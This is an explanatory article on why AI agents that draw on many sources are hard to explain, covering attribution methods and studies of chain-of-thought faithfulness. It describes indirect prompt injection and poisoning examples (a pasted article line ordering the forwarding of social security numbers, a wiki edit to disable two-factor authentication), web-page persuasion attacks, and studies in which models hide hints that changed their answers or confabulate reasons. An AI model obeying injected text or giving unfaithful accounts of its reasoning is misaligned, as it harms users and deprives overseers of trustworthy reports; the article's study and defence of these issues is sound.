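# Why AI agents that draw on many sources are hard to explain, and how injected instructions and poisoned data steer them

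## How an agent turns many sources into a sequence of actions

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions, such as running a search or sending an e-mail, and reads their results until it finishes a task. A language model by itself only takes in text and writes more text. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) lists perception, memory, tools and a feedback loop as the parts an agent adds, so that the model's output can affect other systems. With early coding assistants, for example, a programmer pasted a snippet into a chat window and got a suggestion back. Newer ones go through a whole codebase, look up documentation, edit several files and run the result.

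Agents often work with text written by many people. Suppose a manager asks a company's AI purchasing agent to choose a supplier for 40 laptops. The agent reads the request, the company's purchasing policy, a note it saved during an earlier job, the web pages of two suppliers, and the output of a price tool. It uses these six texts, which have nearly as many authors, to choose one supplier. If the choice looks odd, someone will want to know which of the texts led to it and whether one of their authors intended that result.

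### The loop

Mixing reasoning with action in agents goes back to *ReAct* (2022). *ReAct* enlarged the set A of actions an agent can take in its environment to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. A piece of text from L, called a "thought", doesn't change the environment or return a result, but it stays in the text the model reads next, so it can affect the following action.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside OpenAI's coding agent Codex. When a request arrives, the agent assembles a context from general instructions for the model, a list of available tools, and a description of what the agent may do on this machine, followed by the user's message. Software converts this context into tokens, integers that each stand for a word or a piece of one. The model replies with new tokens, often some reasoning first, and then either a final message to the user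 or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request, typically the name of a function with its arguments. The surrounding program, not the model, runs the function, appends the call and its output to the context, and sends the full context back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a message instead of another call, which can take hundreds of rounds.

Codex sends the full history again each round, and Bolin points out that the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, so a provider can reuse the computation for the unchanged part. It also means that whatever the agent read in the first round is still in the input in the last round and may still affect what the agent does. This holds until the context approaches the model's length limit, when Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted. After that, even a complete copy of the input doesn't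 show in plain text everything the model is working from.

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write one full run as a trajectory:

τ = (s0, a0, o0, s1, a1, o1, ..., sT)

Here s0 is the agent's initial internal state, a0 is its first action (tool calls included), and o0 is the resulting observation, such as a search result. The next state, s1, reflects that observation. The agent then acts again, and so on until the run ends in state sT. Chaduvula and colleagues don't define "state" precisely. For an agent like Codex, the simplest reading is that the state is the context, so s1 is s0 with a0 and o0 appended. Thoughts then count as part of each action's text, since they produce no observations of their own.

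The action a5 depends on the state s5, which contains the observation o4, and the agent received o4 only because it took action a4. An observation can therefore affect the outcome directly, as text still in the context at the last step, or indirectly, by leading the agent to read something else. Agents usually sample the model's output, so the same state can also lead to different actions on different runs.

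### One stream, several roles

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that system instructions, the user's question, retrieved pages and the model's own earlier reasoning all reach the model as a single stream of tokens. A person comparing suppliers would have the policy and a brochure open in separate windows and would hardly mix them up, but in the model's stream only role tags separate the sources. These tags are special markers that label each stretch of text, and developers train models to give text under some tags more authority than text under others.

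| Role | Text under this tag | Authority it should carry |
|---|---|---|
| System | General rules from the company that provides the model | Overrides every role below |
| Developer | Instructions from whoever built the application | Binding unless a system rule conflicts |
| User | The request | Binding within the limits above |
| Reasoning | The model's chain of thought, written before it answers or acts | The model should trust it and act on its conclusions |
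| Assistant | The model's earlier messages | The model should continue from them, but they cannot override a user |
| Tool | Web pages, files, search results, program output | Information to use, never commands to obey |

Published rules agree on the upper rows and differ a little on the lower ones. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, gives no authority to assistant messages, tool messages, or text quoted inside other messages. OpenAI's *harmony response format*, which covers its open-weight models, uses a single ranking with tool last and assistant just above it. Anthropic's document on the intended conduct of its Claude models separates principals (Anthropic, the businesses that deploy Claude, and users) from "conversational inputs" such as documents and tool results, but avoids a strict ranking. Claude should treat an instruction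 inside such an input as a fact about the input. It may still trust some inputs more than others, for example a well-established programming tool over an unreliable website.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the ranking an exact form, for the order system, developer, user, tool. Start with B0, the set of all possible responses. Then go down the roles, and for the role in position i let C(i) be the set of responses that its instructions permit:

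B(i) = B(i−1) ∩ C(i) if the two sets have a response in common; otherwise B(i) = B(i−1)

If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response satisfies both. The system message takes priority, so the model should refuse.

This rule only settles conflicts, so it protects less than it may seem to. Suppose a supplier's web page contains a line asking AI systems to recommend that supplier. The manager asked for a supplier without naming one, so complying would violate no higher-priority instruction. The two sets overlap, and by the formula alone the model should do as the page asks. Preventing this requires a further premise, that text from tools has no authority to give instructions. OpenAI's rule includes that premise, but the formula does not, although Guo and colleagues describe tool messages as untrusted.

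That rule is only a default, and OpenAI lets a user delegate authority to a tool result. Someone who asks a coding agent to build a feature expects it to follow the README file in the project folder. Similarly, the manager wants the agent to obey the purchasing policy, even though it comes back from a search under a tool tag, just as a supplier's advertising does. OpenAI leaves such cases to the model's judgement. The model should ignore instructions clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that the user clearly intended and that carry little risk, and ask first when an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects.

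Tags are also a poor record of where text came from. In Codex, according to Bolin, the user tag covers the words the user typed, a description of the working folder, and instructions that the program gathers from several places. A tool tag can identify the browser as the tool, but it doesn't distinguish between two rival suppliers' pages opened in that browser. Models should go by the tags, but Ye and colleagues find that they often go by how a text sounds instead.

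### How outside text gets in

Retrieval fetches text that resembles the query from a collection called the knowledge base. In a common setup, a program cuts the documents into passages, and a second model turns each passage into a list of numbers so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. The program converts the query the same way and copies the few passages with the closest lists into the context. Answering with the help of these passages is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In its basic form, the procedure tests only for resemblance, so a query about buying laptops can retrieve a passage on that subject regardless of whether it is true or who wrote it.

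Memory is text that an agent stores in one step or session and reads again later. Zhu and colleagues describe several layers: episodic memory (past events), semantic memory (facts) and procedural memory (ways of doing things). Some systems keep these in vector databases, which also search by resemblance. Unlike an ordinary knowledge base, memory is written by the agent itself. The purchasing agent's note might summarize a web page that the agent read months ago without mentioning the page, so that a stranger's claim later looks like the agent's own experience.

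In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in outside content that an agent reads while working for someone else, rather than typing them into the conversation as in a direct injection. OpenAI gives the example of a user who pastes in an article on productivity and wants an e-mail summarising it. The article's last line is an instruction to search the user's mail for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. Because the user pasted the article without quotation marks, the line appears under the user tag and seems to have the user's full authority. OpenAI wants the model to infer where the foreign text begins and to ask before acting on that line.

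Poisoning adds or alters stored content to mislead an agent that later retrieves it. The stored text may contain an injection. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the assistant to follow the security procedures on the company's internal wiki, where an attacker has added directions to turn off two-factor authentication. Poisoned text can also mislead the agent without instructing it, as when someone changes the preferred warranty in the purchasing policy from two years to three. Telling the model to treat retrieved text as information rather than instructions does not help here, because the model will use the false figure as information.

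### Cause, account and justification

An "explanation" of behaviour can mean its cause, a readable account of it, or a justification for it. Say a recruiter rejects an applicant at the end of a long day and writes in the file that the applicant lacks a certificate. Tiredness is the cause, since the recruiter would have let the same application through that morning. The note is the account, and the missing certificate is a justification, which may be sound if the job requires one. Yet anyone who relies on the note to predict the recruiter's next decision will get it wrong.

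A faithful explanation names the factors that actually produced the behaviour, whether or not they justify it well. The recruiter's note is unfaithful even though the applicant really has no certificate. Checking whether a suspected factor was a cause requires changing it and seeing whether the behaviour changes too, because a closer reading of the explanation cannot show this.

Zhu and colleagues make a related distinction between interpretability, a person's ability to understand the cause of a decision, and explainability, the techniques for making a model's workings understandable, though they note that many people use the two words interchangeably. The difference between a decision's cause and the account given of it matters for agents, because the model that chose the action often writes the account as well. Chaduvula and colleagues call an agent's reasoning traces self-reported and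 warn that they can diverge from the real causes, especially when tool results, memory updates or retrieved text dominate the later decisions. The purchasing agent depends on all three, so its traces could diverge in this way.

### The purchasing agent's run

The manager asks the agent to choose a supplier for 40 laptops in line with the company's purchasing policy, and to draft the order. By mentioning the policy, the manager gives it some authority. The candidates are two invented companies, Alder and Birch. The run takes six rounds, and the model writes a few lines of reasoning before each tool call.

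1. The starting state s0 holds the system and developer instructions, the list of tools and the request. The agent searches the knowledge base for the purchasing policy (a0) and gets back a passage (o0): the company prefers a three-year warranty and a reasonable price.
2. The agent searches its memory for laptop suppliers (a1) and finds a note from an earlier session (o1): Birch was reliable on the last order.
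3. It opens Alder's web page (a2). Alder offers a two-year warranty and delivery within one week (o2).
4. It opens Birch's web page (a3). Birch offers a three-year warranty and delivery within two weeks, and adds a long passage about its service to business customers (o3).
5. It calls the price tool for both (a4), which returns $890 per laptop from Alder and $940 from Birch (o4).
6. It drafts an order with Birch for $37,600 (a5), and the order system confirms the draft (o5). In the final state, s6, the agent closes with a message to the manager: Birch best fits the purchasing policy, with a three-year warranty at a competitive price.

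Alder would have cost $2,000 less and promised delivery a week sooner. The manager compares the two prices and asks why the agent chose Birch. The agent's closing message gives a reasonable justification, since the policy does favour the longer warranty. But it omits the memory note, which was in the context before the agent saw either supplier's page and may have influenced everything after it. It also omits the long passage on Birch's page, which the manager has never read. All of these texts were in the model's context when it drafted the order. A log of the run would confirm this, but it wouldn't show which texts affected the decision.

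## Why scores of input importance do not explain a sequence of actions

The obvious way to learn which texts in the purchasing agent's context led it to choose Birch is to remove one and check whether the order still goes to Birch. Several well-known methods do a version of this, scoring each part of an input by its importance to the output. Two of them, SHAP and LIME, require only a model's inputs and outputs, as Zhu and colleagues note. Researchers developed these methods for models that make one prediction from one input. An agent's run is a chain of such predictions, and most of the difficulty in explaining it comes from the links between them.

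### Scoring one step

The versions for language models all start with a context divided into units, the action that the agent took, and a model whose probabilities the investigator can read. A unit may be a sentence, a document or a whole step of a run. The investigator deletes some units, gives the model the rest, and reads the probability it now assigns to the original action, so the model doesn't have to act again. The result is one score per unit.

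*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) writes this as a function f(v). The list v has one entry per unit, 0 if the unit is deleted and 1 if it is kept, and f(v) is the probability of the original response given the query and the remaining units. The methods differ in which deletions they try and how they turn the results into scores.

Leave-one-out deletes each unit in turn and puts it back before deleting the next. A unit's score is the drop in probability while it is missing. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, use this form for agents:

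score(i) = (1/|y|) · [log p(y | all units) − log p(y | all units except i)]

Here y is the text of the action and |y| is its length in tokens. Dividing by |y| keeps an action from getting a large score just because it is long. Chen and colleagues treat a tool call and its result as a single unit, so a deletion never leaves a result in the history without the call that produced it.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Start with an empty context, add the units one at a time in some order, and note how much each one raises the probability when it arrives. A unit's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders. For n units, with f(S) as the probability when only the units in the set S are present:

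φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)], summed over every set S that leaves out i

Shapley values always add up to the difference between the model's output with the full context and its output with an empty one. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, applies them to a model's input features.

LIME fits a simple stand-in, or surrogate, for the model. Each test switches off a random set of features and records the model's output. LIME then fits a weighted sum to those outputs, counting each feature as one if it was on and zero if it was off, and the weights serve as the scores. Tests closer to the original input count for more in the fit, so the surrogate is local, meaning that it describes the model's behaviour around one prediction. LIME also uses a fitting procedure, LASSO, that sets many weights to exactly zero, which leaves a short list to read. With one weighting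 of the tests, LIME's scores become estimates of SHAP values.

ContextCite adapts LIME to text generation. It deletes each unit with probability one half, gives every test the same weight, and fits log(f/(1−f)) instead of f, because a straight line fitted to f could give probabilities below 0 or above 1. It needs few tests if only a few units matter. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored 98 sentences with 32 tests. That still takes 32 times as much compute as writing the response, although the tests can run in parallel.

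All of these scores measure how much an input caused the output. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish contributive attribution, which identifies the text that led the model to a statement, from corroborative attribution, which identifies text that supports the statement. A source can fully support a statement and still score near zero if the model had already learned the fact in training.

### Two documents that approve the same supplier

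Suppose the purchasing agent's context holds two documents, each of which approves supplier X. In this invented example, the agent buys from X with probability 0.9 if at least one of the documents is present and 0.1 if neither is.

Deleting the first document leaves the probability at 0.9 because the second is still there, so the first document's leave-one-out score is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. The second document scores 0 for the same reason, although deleting both would cut the probability to 0.1.

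Each document's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders in which the documents can be added. The first document added raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, a rise of 0.8, and the second adds nothing. Each document comes first in one order, so each gets (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.4. The two scores add up to 0.8, the whole effect.

The apparent advantage of Shapley values disappears if the company changes its rule. Suppose a purchase now requires two approvals, so the probability is 0.9 with both documents and 0.1 with one or none.

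| Situation | Leave-one-out score of each document | Shapley value of each document |
|---|---|---|
| Either document is enough | 0 | 0.4 |
| The purchase requires both | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The Shapley values are the same whether or not withdrawing one approval would have stopped the purchase, so a manager can't tell from a score of 0.4 which is the case. Leave-one-out gives the right answer in both situations, but it would be a serious mistake to read its two zeros as meaning that the documents didn't matter.

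ContextCite has a different problem, which is that it can fail when many documents are each enough on their own. In the earlier case, where either of two documents is enough, assume it tests all four combinations equally often. Without LASSO's pull towards zero, the best-fitting line gives the documents equal weights and predicts probabilities of 0.25, 0.75 and 0.96 for none, one and both. The true values are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, so the fit is inaccurate but usable. With ten such documents, the method usually fails. A random deletion of half the units nearly always leaves at least one of the ten in place, and the chance that this happens in all 32 tests is (1 − 1/1024)^32, or about 97%. Every test then returns 0.9, so every document scores zero.

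Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that their method may fail when many sources contain the same information, and they suggest holding back a few tests to check the fit. But in the ten-document case, the held-back tests would almost certainly also return 0.9, so the fit would look perfect. Such repetition is common in company knowledge bases, where the same policy appears in a handbook, a wiki and an old e-mail. An attacker could also exploit this weakness by planting one false claim in several documents.

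Sampling orders at random, as practical Shapley methods do, handles the ten documents well because every order starts from an empty context and so includes the jump. But it requires many evaluations. Exact Shapley values require even more, because they need f for every subset of units. Forty units have 2^40 subsets, about 1.1 trillion, which would take 35 years at a thousand evaluations a second. *AgentSHAP* (2025), which scores how much each of an agent's tools contributed to its response, avoids this by using random orders. For 40 units, a hundred orders require roughly 4,000 evaluations.

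Forty units is a realistic number. In *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) ran leave-one-out on recorded agent histories and needed an average of 41 passes through the model, which fits about 40 units plus one pass with nothing deleted. Scoring one action took about 10 to 13 seconds with models of two to three billion parameters. That is practical for one suspicious action but less so for a whole run. If each round adds one unit, scoring every action in a run of 300 rounds takes about 45,000 evaluations, even with leave-one-out.

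Many agents also run on models that outsiders can reach only through a provider's interface. Liu and colleagues therefore score the history with small open models, without querying the model that acted. They say that their method's output doesn't establish what happened inside that model.

### One action, several decisions

Even for a single step, an investigator has to decide what to score. The purchasing agent's draft order contains a supplier, a quantity and a total of $37,600. The model could hardly have produced that total without the price tool's output. If the investigator scores the text of the whole order, the price tool may well get the highest score, even though the prices it returned favoured Alder.

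Liu and colleagues describe the same problem in a customer-service run where the agent cancels a flight reservation. The decision to cancel rests on the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, but the reservation number in the same tool call comes from the customer's original request. Liu and colleagues make the investigator's question part of the input, so questions about the policy and the number can lead to different sources. ContextCite offers the simpler remedy of scoring only a chosen part of the output. For the manager's question, this would be the word "Birch".

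However, ContextCite scores that word while leaving in place everything the model wrote before it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a response that reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," where the birth year comes from a document. When ContextCite scores the second sentence, the document may get no credit, because the first sentence still contains the year. Similarly, if the purchasing agent has already chosen Birch in its reasoning before the tool call, deleting Birch's web page at that point will barely change the next word.

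### How the original source drops out

Stored notes cause the same loss on a larger scale. Suppose the purchasing agent's note about Birch came from a web page that the agent read months before the manager's request. The page isn't in the current context, so deleting parts of that context can't measure the page's effect. The scores assign the importance to the note instead.

In an example with invented numbers, the agent buys from Birch with probability 0.9 when it has the note and 0.3 when it doesn't. It writes the note in 80% of the sessions in which it reads the page, and never otherwise. Leave-one-out on the current context gives the note a score of 0.6 and gives the page no score. Over whole histories, the probability of a later order with Birch is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 if the agent reads the page and 0.3 if it never does. The page therefore raised the probability by 0.48, so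 whoever wrote it had a large influence on the purchase, but the scores trace the purchase only as far as the agent's own note.

Keeping the page in the context would not fix this. The page and the note would then resemble the two documents that approve supplier X, where deleting either one leaves the other to convey the same message. The problem is that these methods delete a text but keep everything the agent wrote because of it. The model then reads a history that could not have occurred, in which the agent summarizes a page it never opened. Measuring a page's full effect requires removing the page and rerunning the agent from just before it read it. Because agents sample their output, one rerun isn't enough, and the tools must respond in every rerun as they did the first time.

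Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, try to account for the order of events with less computation. They reveal the recorded history to the model one unit at a time and measure how much each new unit raises the probability of the final action. If the page and the note are both in that history, the page gets credit because it comes before the note. But this amounts to a Shapley calculation with only one order, so in the two-document example, the document the agent happened to open first would get 0.8 and the other 0. And if the agent read the page in an earlier session, the recorded history still begins too late to include it.

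Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, measured this loss in conversations between customers and agents that use tools, and named it provenance collapse. In one of their examples, an airline agent tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. A single pass of scoring ranks the preceding tool result highest, but that result confirms that the booking has been cancelled and contains nothing about insurance. The claim goes back to an earlier message in which the agent worked out that the customer was eligible by combining the customer's statement about their health with an insurance entry from a lookup. That lookup depended on a user ID that the customer had supplied near the start.

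Tokengeist addresses this by scoring repeatedly, working backwards from the claim. It scores earlier turns by their importance to the claim and keeps up to three with the highest scores. If one of these is the agent's own message, it scores everything before that message in the same way. If one is a tool result, it moves to the call that requested the result. Each path ends at a message from the user or the system, or after eight steps.

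Across four open models, a single pass recovered 11–38% of the original sources, and the repeated version recovered 82–94%. Part of this gap comes from the setup, because the reference answers trace back to the original messages and a single pass will usually stop before reaching them. Language models also wrote those reference answers, with people checking a sample and settling the worst disagreements, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The airline example is stronger evidence, because the top-ranked text there could neither support nor refute the claim.

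Tokengeist works from the recorded conversation, so for the purchasing agent it would trace back to the memory note, then to the search that fetched the note, and then to the manager's request. It would not reach the web page from months ago unless the memory system had kept a record linking the note to the page.

### An experiment with scores and judged runs

Chaduvula and colleagues tested the claim that importance scores suit single predictions but fail on agents. They began with a classifier that sorts job advertisements into IT and non-IT. They altered the inputs slightly and compared the rankings of important words before and after, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely. The correlation was 0.86 for a simple model based on word frequencies and 0.61 for a small neural network. The simple model's rankings were therefore more stable, though a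 stable ranking can still be wrong.

The agent experiments used two sets of tasks. TAU-bench Airline has 50 customer-service tasks, such as rebooking a flight, and AssistantBench has 33 tasks on the open web. A language model, GPT-5, read the log of each run without being told the outcome and checked it against six rubrics. One rubric was state tracking, or whether the agent kept a consistent picture of the situation from step to step. In the airline runs, GPT-5 flagged inconsistent state tracking in 53% of failures and 19% of successes. Flagged runs succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for the others.

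Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that importance scores cannot reliably diagnose where an agent's run went wrong, whereas judged logs can. Their experiment doesn't test the claim about importance scores. They applied SHAP to a small model trained to predict from the six yes-or-no rubric labels whether a run had succeeded, not to the agent or anything it read. SHAP ranked alignment with the user's intent first and consistent state tracking second. Because those labels were the model's only inputs, SHAP could not have scored any web page, tool result or note. It remains open whether leave-one-out on the agents' contexts would have found the faulty steps.

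The evidence for judged logs is weaker than it appears from the headline figures. The labels come from a model judge, and the paper leaves human checks of them to future work. According to the abstract, inconsistent tracking "reduces success probability by 49%". This wording presents an association as a cause, but hard tasks could produce both inconsistent tracking and failure. The judge may also find more fault with a run that is visibly going badly, even without being told the result.

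The counts are also small, since the published rates correspond to 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes. If the flag and the outcome were unrelated, a gap at least this large would occur about 3 times in 100 by Fisher's exact test. The study compared six rubrics on each of two benchmarks, which makes it more likely that at least one such gap would appear by chance. On AssistantBench, the same flag was no more common in failures than in successes, but this is very weak evidence because only two runs succeeded.

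Those rates also imply 31 successes in the airline runs, while the paper's table of runs lists 28. If three of the runs counted as successes were failures, the ratio of 2.7 could be anywhere from 2.1 to 5.5, depending on how many of the three had the flag. The direction of the result stays the same across that range, but its size is uncertain. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that their method supports mainly correlational conclusions. They propose a packet that would join each explanation to the log and to checks on its reliability, which is sensible regardless of the figures.

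The judge's labels describe the problem in terms that a developer can use. "The agent lost track of which flight the customer had" suggests a repair, which a score of 0.4 for the ninth unit doesn't. But the label is still an interpretation of the log, so it needs the same test as any other suspected cause, which is to change the step and run the agent again.

### Where scores still help

Scores work well when the question concerns one step and one text has a large effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues inserted malicious instructions into a language model's context, some written by hand and some generated by automated optimisation. When an injection had changed the response, ContextCite ranked its text first more than 95% of the time for both kinds. A person can then read one sentence instead of a long article. Chen and colleagues mention that some defences use attribution during an agent's run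 to catch actions caused by outside text.

Qian and colleagues found scores useful when nothing had visibly gone wrong. They built a run in which a financial assistant, set up to favour extreme frugality, recommended a $1,000 chair. The highest-scoring step was an earlier message in which the user reported that an expensive laptop had paid for itself. The agent had generalised from that one laptop to the chair. In 81% of cases, the sentence ranked first by leave-one-out was one that human annotators had chosen, and ContextCite did equally well. However, the test covered only eight constructed runs and scored only sentences within steps already identified as important.

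People can also use scores to check a justification. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave a model only the highest-scoring sources for one of its own answers and asked whether the answer followed from them. The model judged the answer's accuracy better this way than with the full context. The manager could similarly check the agent's closing message, which credits the purchasing policy. Someone would score the sources for the choice of "Birch" at the point where the agent first settles on it, and see whether the policy ranks near the top. If the long passage on Birch's page ranks higher, the manager should read that passage, because the score alone can't show whether the model treated it as information about the supplier or followed an instruction in it.

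## What an agent's written reasoning reveals and what it leaves out

The purchasing agent wrote a few lines of plain-language reasoning before each tool call, and the manager could read them. This chain of thought may mention the memory note that the agent left out of its closing message. How much the manager can rely on this reasoning depends on how it was related to the agent's choice.

### Used, partly used or written to fit

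Suppose that just before drafting the order, the agent wrote that the policy prefers a three-year warranty and only Birch offers one. The model may have used this reasoning, in which case it would have drafted an order with Alder if the reasoning had favoured Alder. It may have used the reasoning only partly, with the memory note also pushing it towards Birch. Or its choice may already have been fixed before the reasoning began, and it wrote reasoning to fit that choice.

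Two comparisons separate these cases. Let x be the context, r the reasoning and a the action, with x′ and r′ as altered versions:

effect of the reasoning = p(a | x, r) − p(a | x, r′)

effect that bypasses the reasoning = p(a | x, r) − p(a | x′, r)

Suppose the agent orders from Birch with probability 0.9. If replacing its written reasoning with reasoning that favours Alder lowers this to 0.1, while deleting the memory note and keeping the original reasoning leaves it at 0.9, then the decision depended on the written reasoning. If replacing the reasoning doesn't change the probability, the written reasoning didn't affect the decision.

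*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) made both comparisons with an agent that handles files. Each test pair had two versions of a history in which a file's lock changed once, so that the file ended up locked in one version and unlocked in the other. When the agent wrote its own reasoning for each version, it moved the file in 37 pairs when it was unlocked and in 4 when it was locked. When the agent was given the reasoning it had written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 39 pairs. Switching the history while keeping the reasoning fixed changed what the agent did in at most two pairs. Without any reasoning, the agent moved the file more often when it was locked (17 pairs) than when it was unlocked (4 pairs), as if it had missed the change. The agent needed the written steps to keep track of the lock, and its action followed them.

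But an agent's written reasoning can determine its decision and still omit what shaped that reasoning. The memory note might have led the purchasing agent to look for points in Birch's favour, and those points might then have determined the order. In both comparisons, the order would then seem to depend on the reasoning alone, because deleting the note afterwards doesn't undo its effect on the reasoning. To detect this, a tester has to change the context before the model starts reasoning and check whether the new reasoning mentions what changed.

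### Hints in the prompt

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added biasing cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that models followed the cues without mentioning them. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut models' written reasoning short or added mistakes to it, and found that the reasoning's effect on the answer varied a lot from task to task. In 2025 Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length by putting hints in their prompts. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

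Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, recounts this history and extends the test to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with each of six kinds of hint added to the prompt, all pointing to a wrong answer. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and that it came from a stolen answer key. If the model switched to the hinted answer, a judge checked its reasoning for an acknowledgement of the hint.

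The 41,832 runs contained 10,276 such switches. The main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied by hint, from 79.4% for the stolen answer key to 53.9% for the professor and 35.5% for the model's supposed earlier answer.

These rates depend heavily on the judge. A second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models, gave 82.6% overall. For the professor hint it gave 97.3%, compared with 53.9% from Claude, probably because the keyword search counted any mention of the professor, while Claude had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. The choice of method also changes how the models rank, with Qwen3.5-27B seventh by one and first by the other. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice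 Anthropic's figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

Chance may also have caused some of the switches. One of the six hints added no text and only moved the wrong answer to first place, yet 186 switches followed it. If chance caused as many of the 650 switches attributed to the "earlier answer" hint, and the reasoning in those cases never mentioned the hint, then the reasoning acknowledged the hint in about 50% of the switches it really caused, rather than 35.5%, which is still only half.

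By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned a hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but the prompt asked the model to select exactly one answer, so a reply may leave out the hint simply because it is brief.

### Hints in the reasoning

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote the opening lines of the model's reasoning themselves, without changing the prompt. The model then continued from those lines as if they were its own. The tasks were 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, where one item (here Einstein) almost always appears. In the planted lines, the researchers told the model to leave that item out, for either a plausible reason (pseudo-scientific groups have misused Einstein's name) or an extreme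 one (hatred of humans).

The experiment produced 45,000 lists, 30,000 of them with a hint. After each of those 30,000, the researchers asked the model why it hadn't mentioned the item. An answer counted as disclosure if it gave the planted reason as the model's own.

| Model | Item in list, no hint | Item in list, plausible / extreme hint | Disclosure, plausible / extreme hint |
|---|---|---|---|
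| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 43.6% / 26.4% | 35.3% / 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 7.1% / 8.1% | 70.9% / 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 13.9% / 7.8% | 14.2% / 1.0% |

The reasoning clearly affected the lists, but when asked about it, the models mostly made up another criterion, such as a diversity of fields.

Some of the disclosure rates are probably too low because they include cases with no omission to explain. Under plausible hints, DeepSeek-R1 kept the item in 43.6% of its lists. Counting only real omissions, its disclosure rate could be as high as 63%. The same correction for extreme hints gives only about 7%, so disclosure is still rare there. Some models may also have been told that their reasoning was private. In a case study with DeepSeek-R1, the system prompt described the reasoning as private and hidden from the user, and one disclosure from the main experiment also calls the reasoning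 private. If the main experiment used a similar prompt, some of the failures to disclose may have come from following it.

This can be reconciled with *Lie to Me*, where models acknowledged the most improper hint most often, because Young judged the models' reasoning, while Hao and colleagues judged a later message to the user. Both results would occur if a model mentioned an embarrassing influence in its reasoning but left it out when writing to a person. The original reasoning is therefore better evidence for the manager than the agent's reply to "why did you choose Birch?"

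### An edit inside the model

In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) edited a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, and left the text itself unchanged. Ou recorded the activations the model forms when it is about to write a haiku on one topic, such as quarks. He then added the topic-specific part of those activations to the same model's activations as it read a request for a haiku about another topic, such as a cellphone.

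The model both reasoned and wrote about quarks. When six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters were asked to repeat the request word for word, they gave the planted topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic. Four of the models wrote haikus that were easy to score, and 95 of those 96 haikus were on the planted topic.

A warning in the prompt that named the true topic restored that topic in only 3% of answers. With this warning, one model invented a story about the user in 46% of its reasoning texts, typically that the user had first asked for one topic and then corrected themselves. Someone who read only the reasoning would see the assistant politely handling a correction that nobody had made. A reader who also had the original request could catch the error by comparing that request with the haiku.

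The attack requires write access to the running model, which an insider or someone who has compromised the server might have. When Ou put the wrong topic into the request as ordinary text, the same warning did correct the model. The result shows that a coherent chain of thought can be wrong about the request itself, but not how often text from outside would cause this.

### What hijacked agents wrote

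Unlike these three studies, *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks placed on web pages. The researchers planted persuasive text with a button or link on copies of six sites, including Gmail and Amazon, and gave agents ordinary tasks there. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked the button or link. This happened in about 25% of 3,780 runs, with rates by model ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1.

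| Study | Where the material went | Who could put it there |
|---|---|---|
| Young | The prompt, with the question | Whoever writes the user's message |
| Hao and colleagues | The start of the model's reasoning | Whoever runs the model |
| Ou | The model's activations | Someone who can alter the running model |
| Korgul and colleagues | Text on a web page | Anyone who can post a review or send an e-mail |

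Models treat the same words differently depending on where they appear. In the case study with DeepSeek-R1, when a line was planted in the user's message, the model explained that the user had asked for the omission. When the same line was planted in the model's reasoning, the model treated the omission as "my own decision", which it then hid. Web text normally reaches the model as a tool result, even if it imitates the style of reasoning, so disclosure rates from the other studies can't be applied to it.

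Korgul and colleagues published a few hand-picked reasoning traces, which illustrate what can happen but not how often. In one, GPT-5 was looking for something in an e-mail, scrolled six times and then clicked the planted button, with no reasoning on record. The planted text had asked for brief narration, and the researchers suggest that this may have suppressed the reasoning. The record could also be empty because the researchers couldn't see the model's reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gave customers only summaries of its models' reasoning as of May 2026, and similar limits may have applied here.

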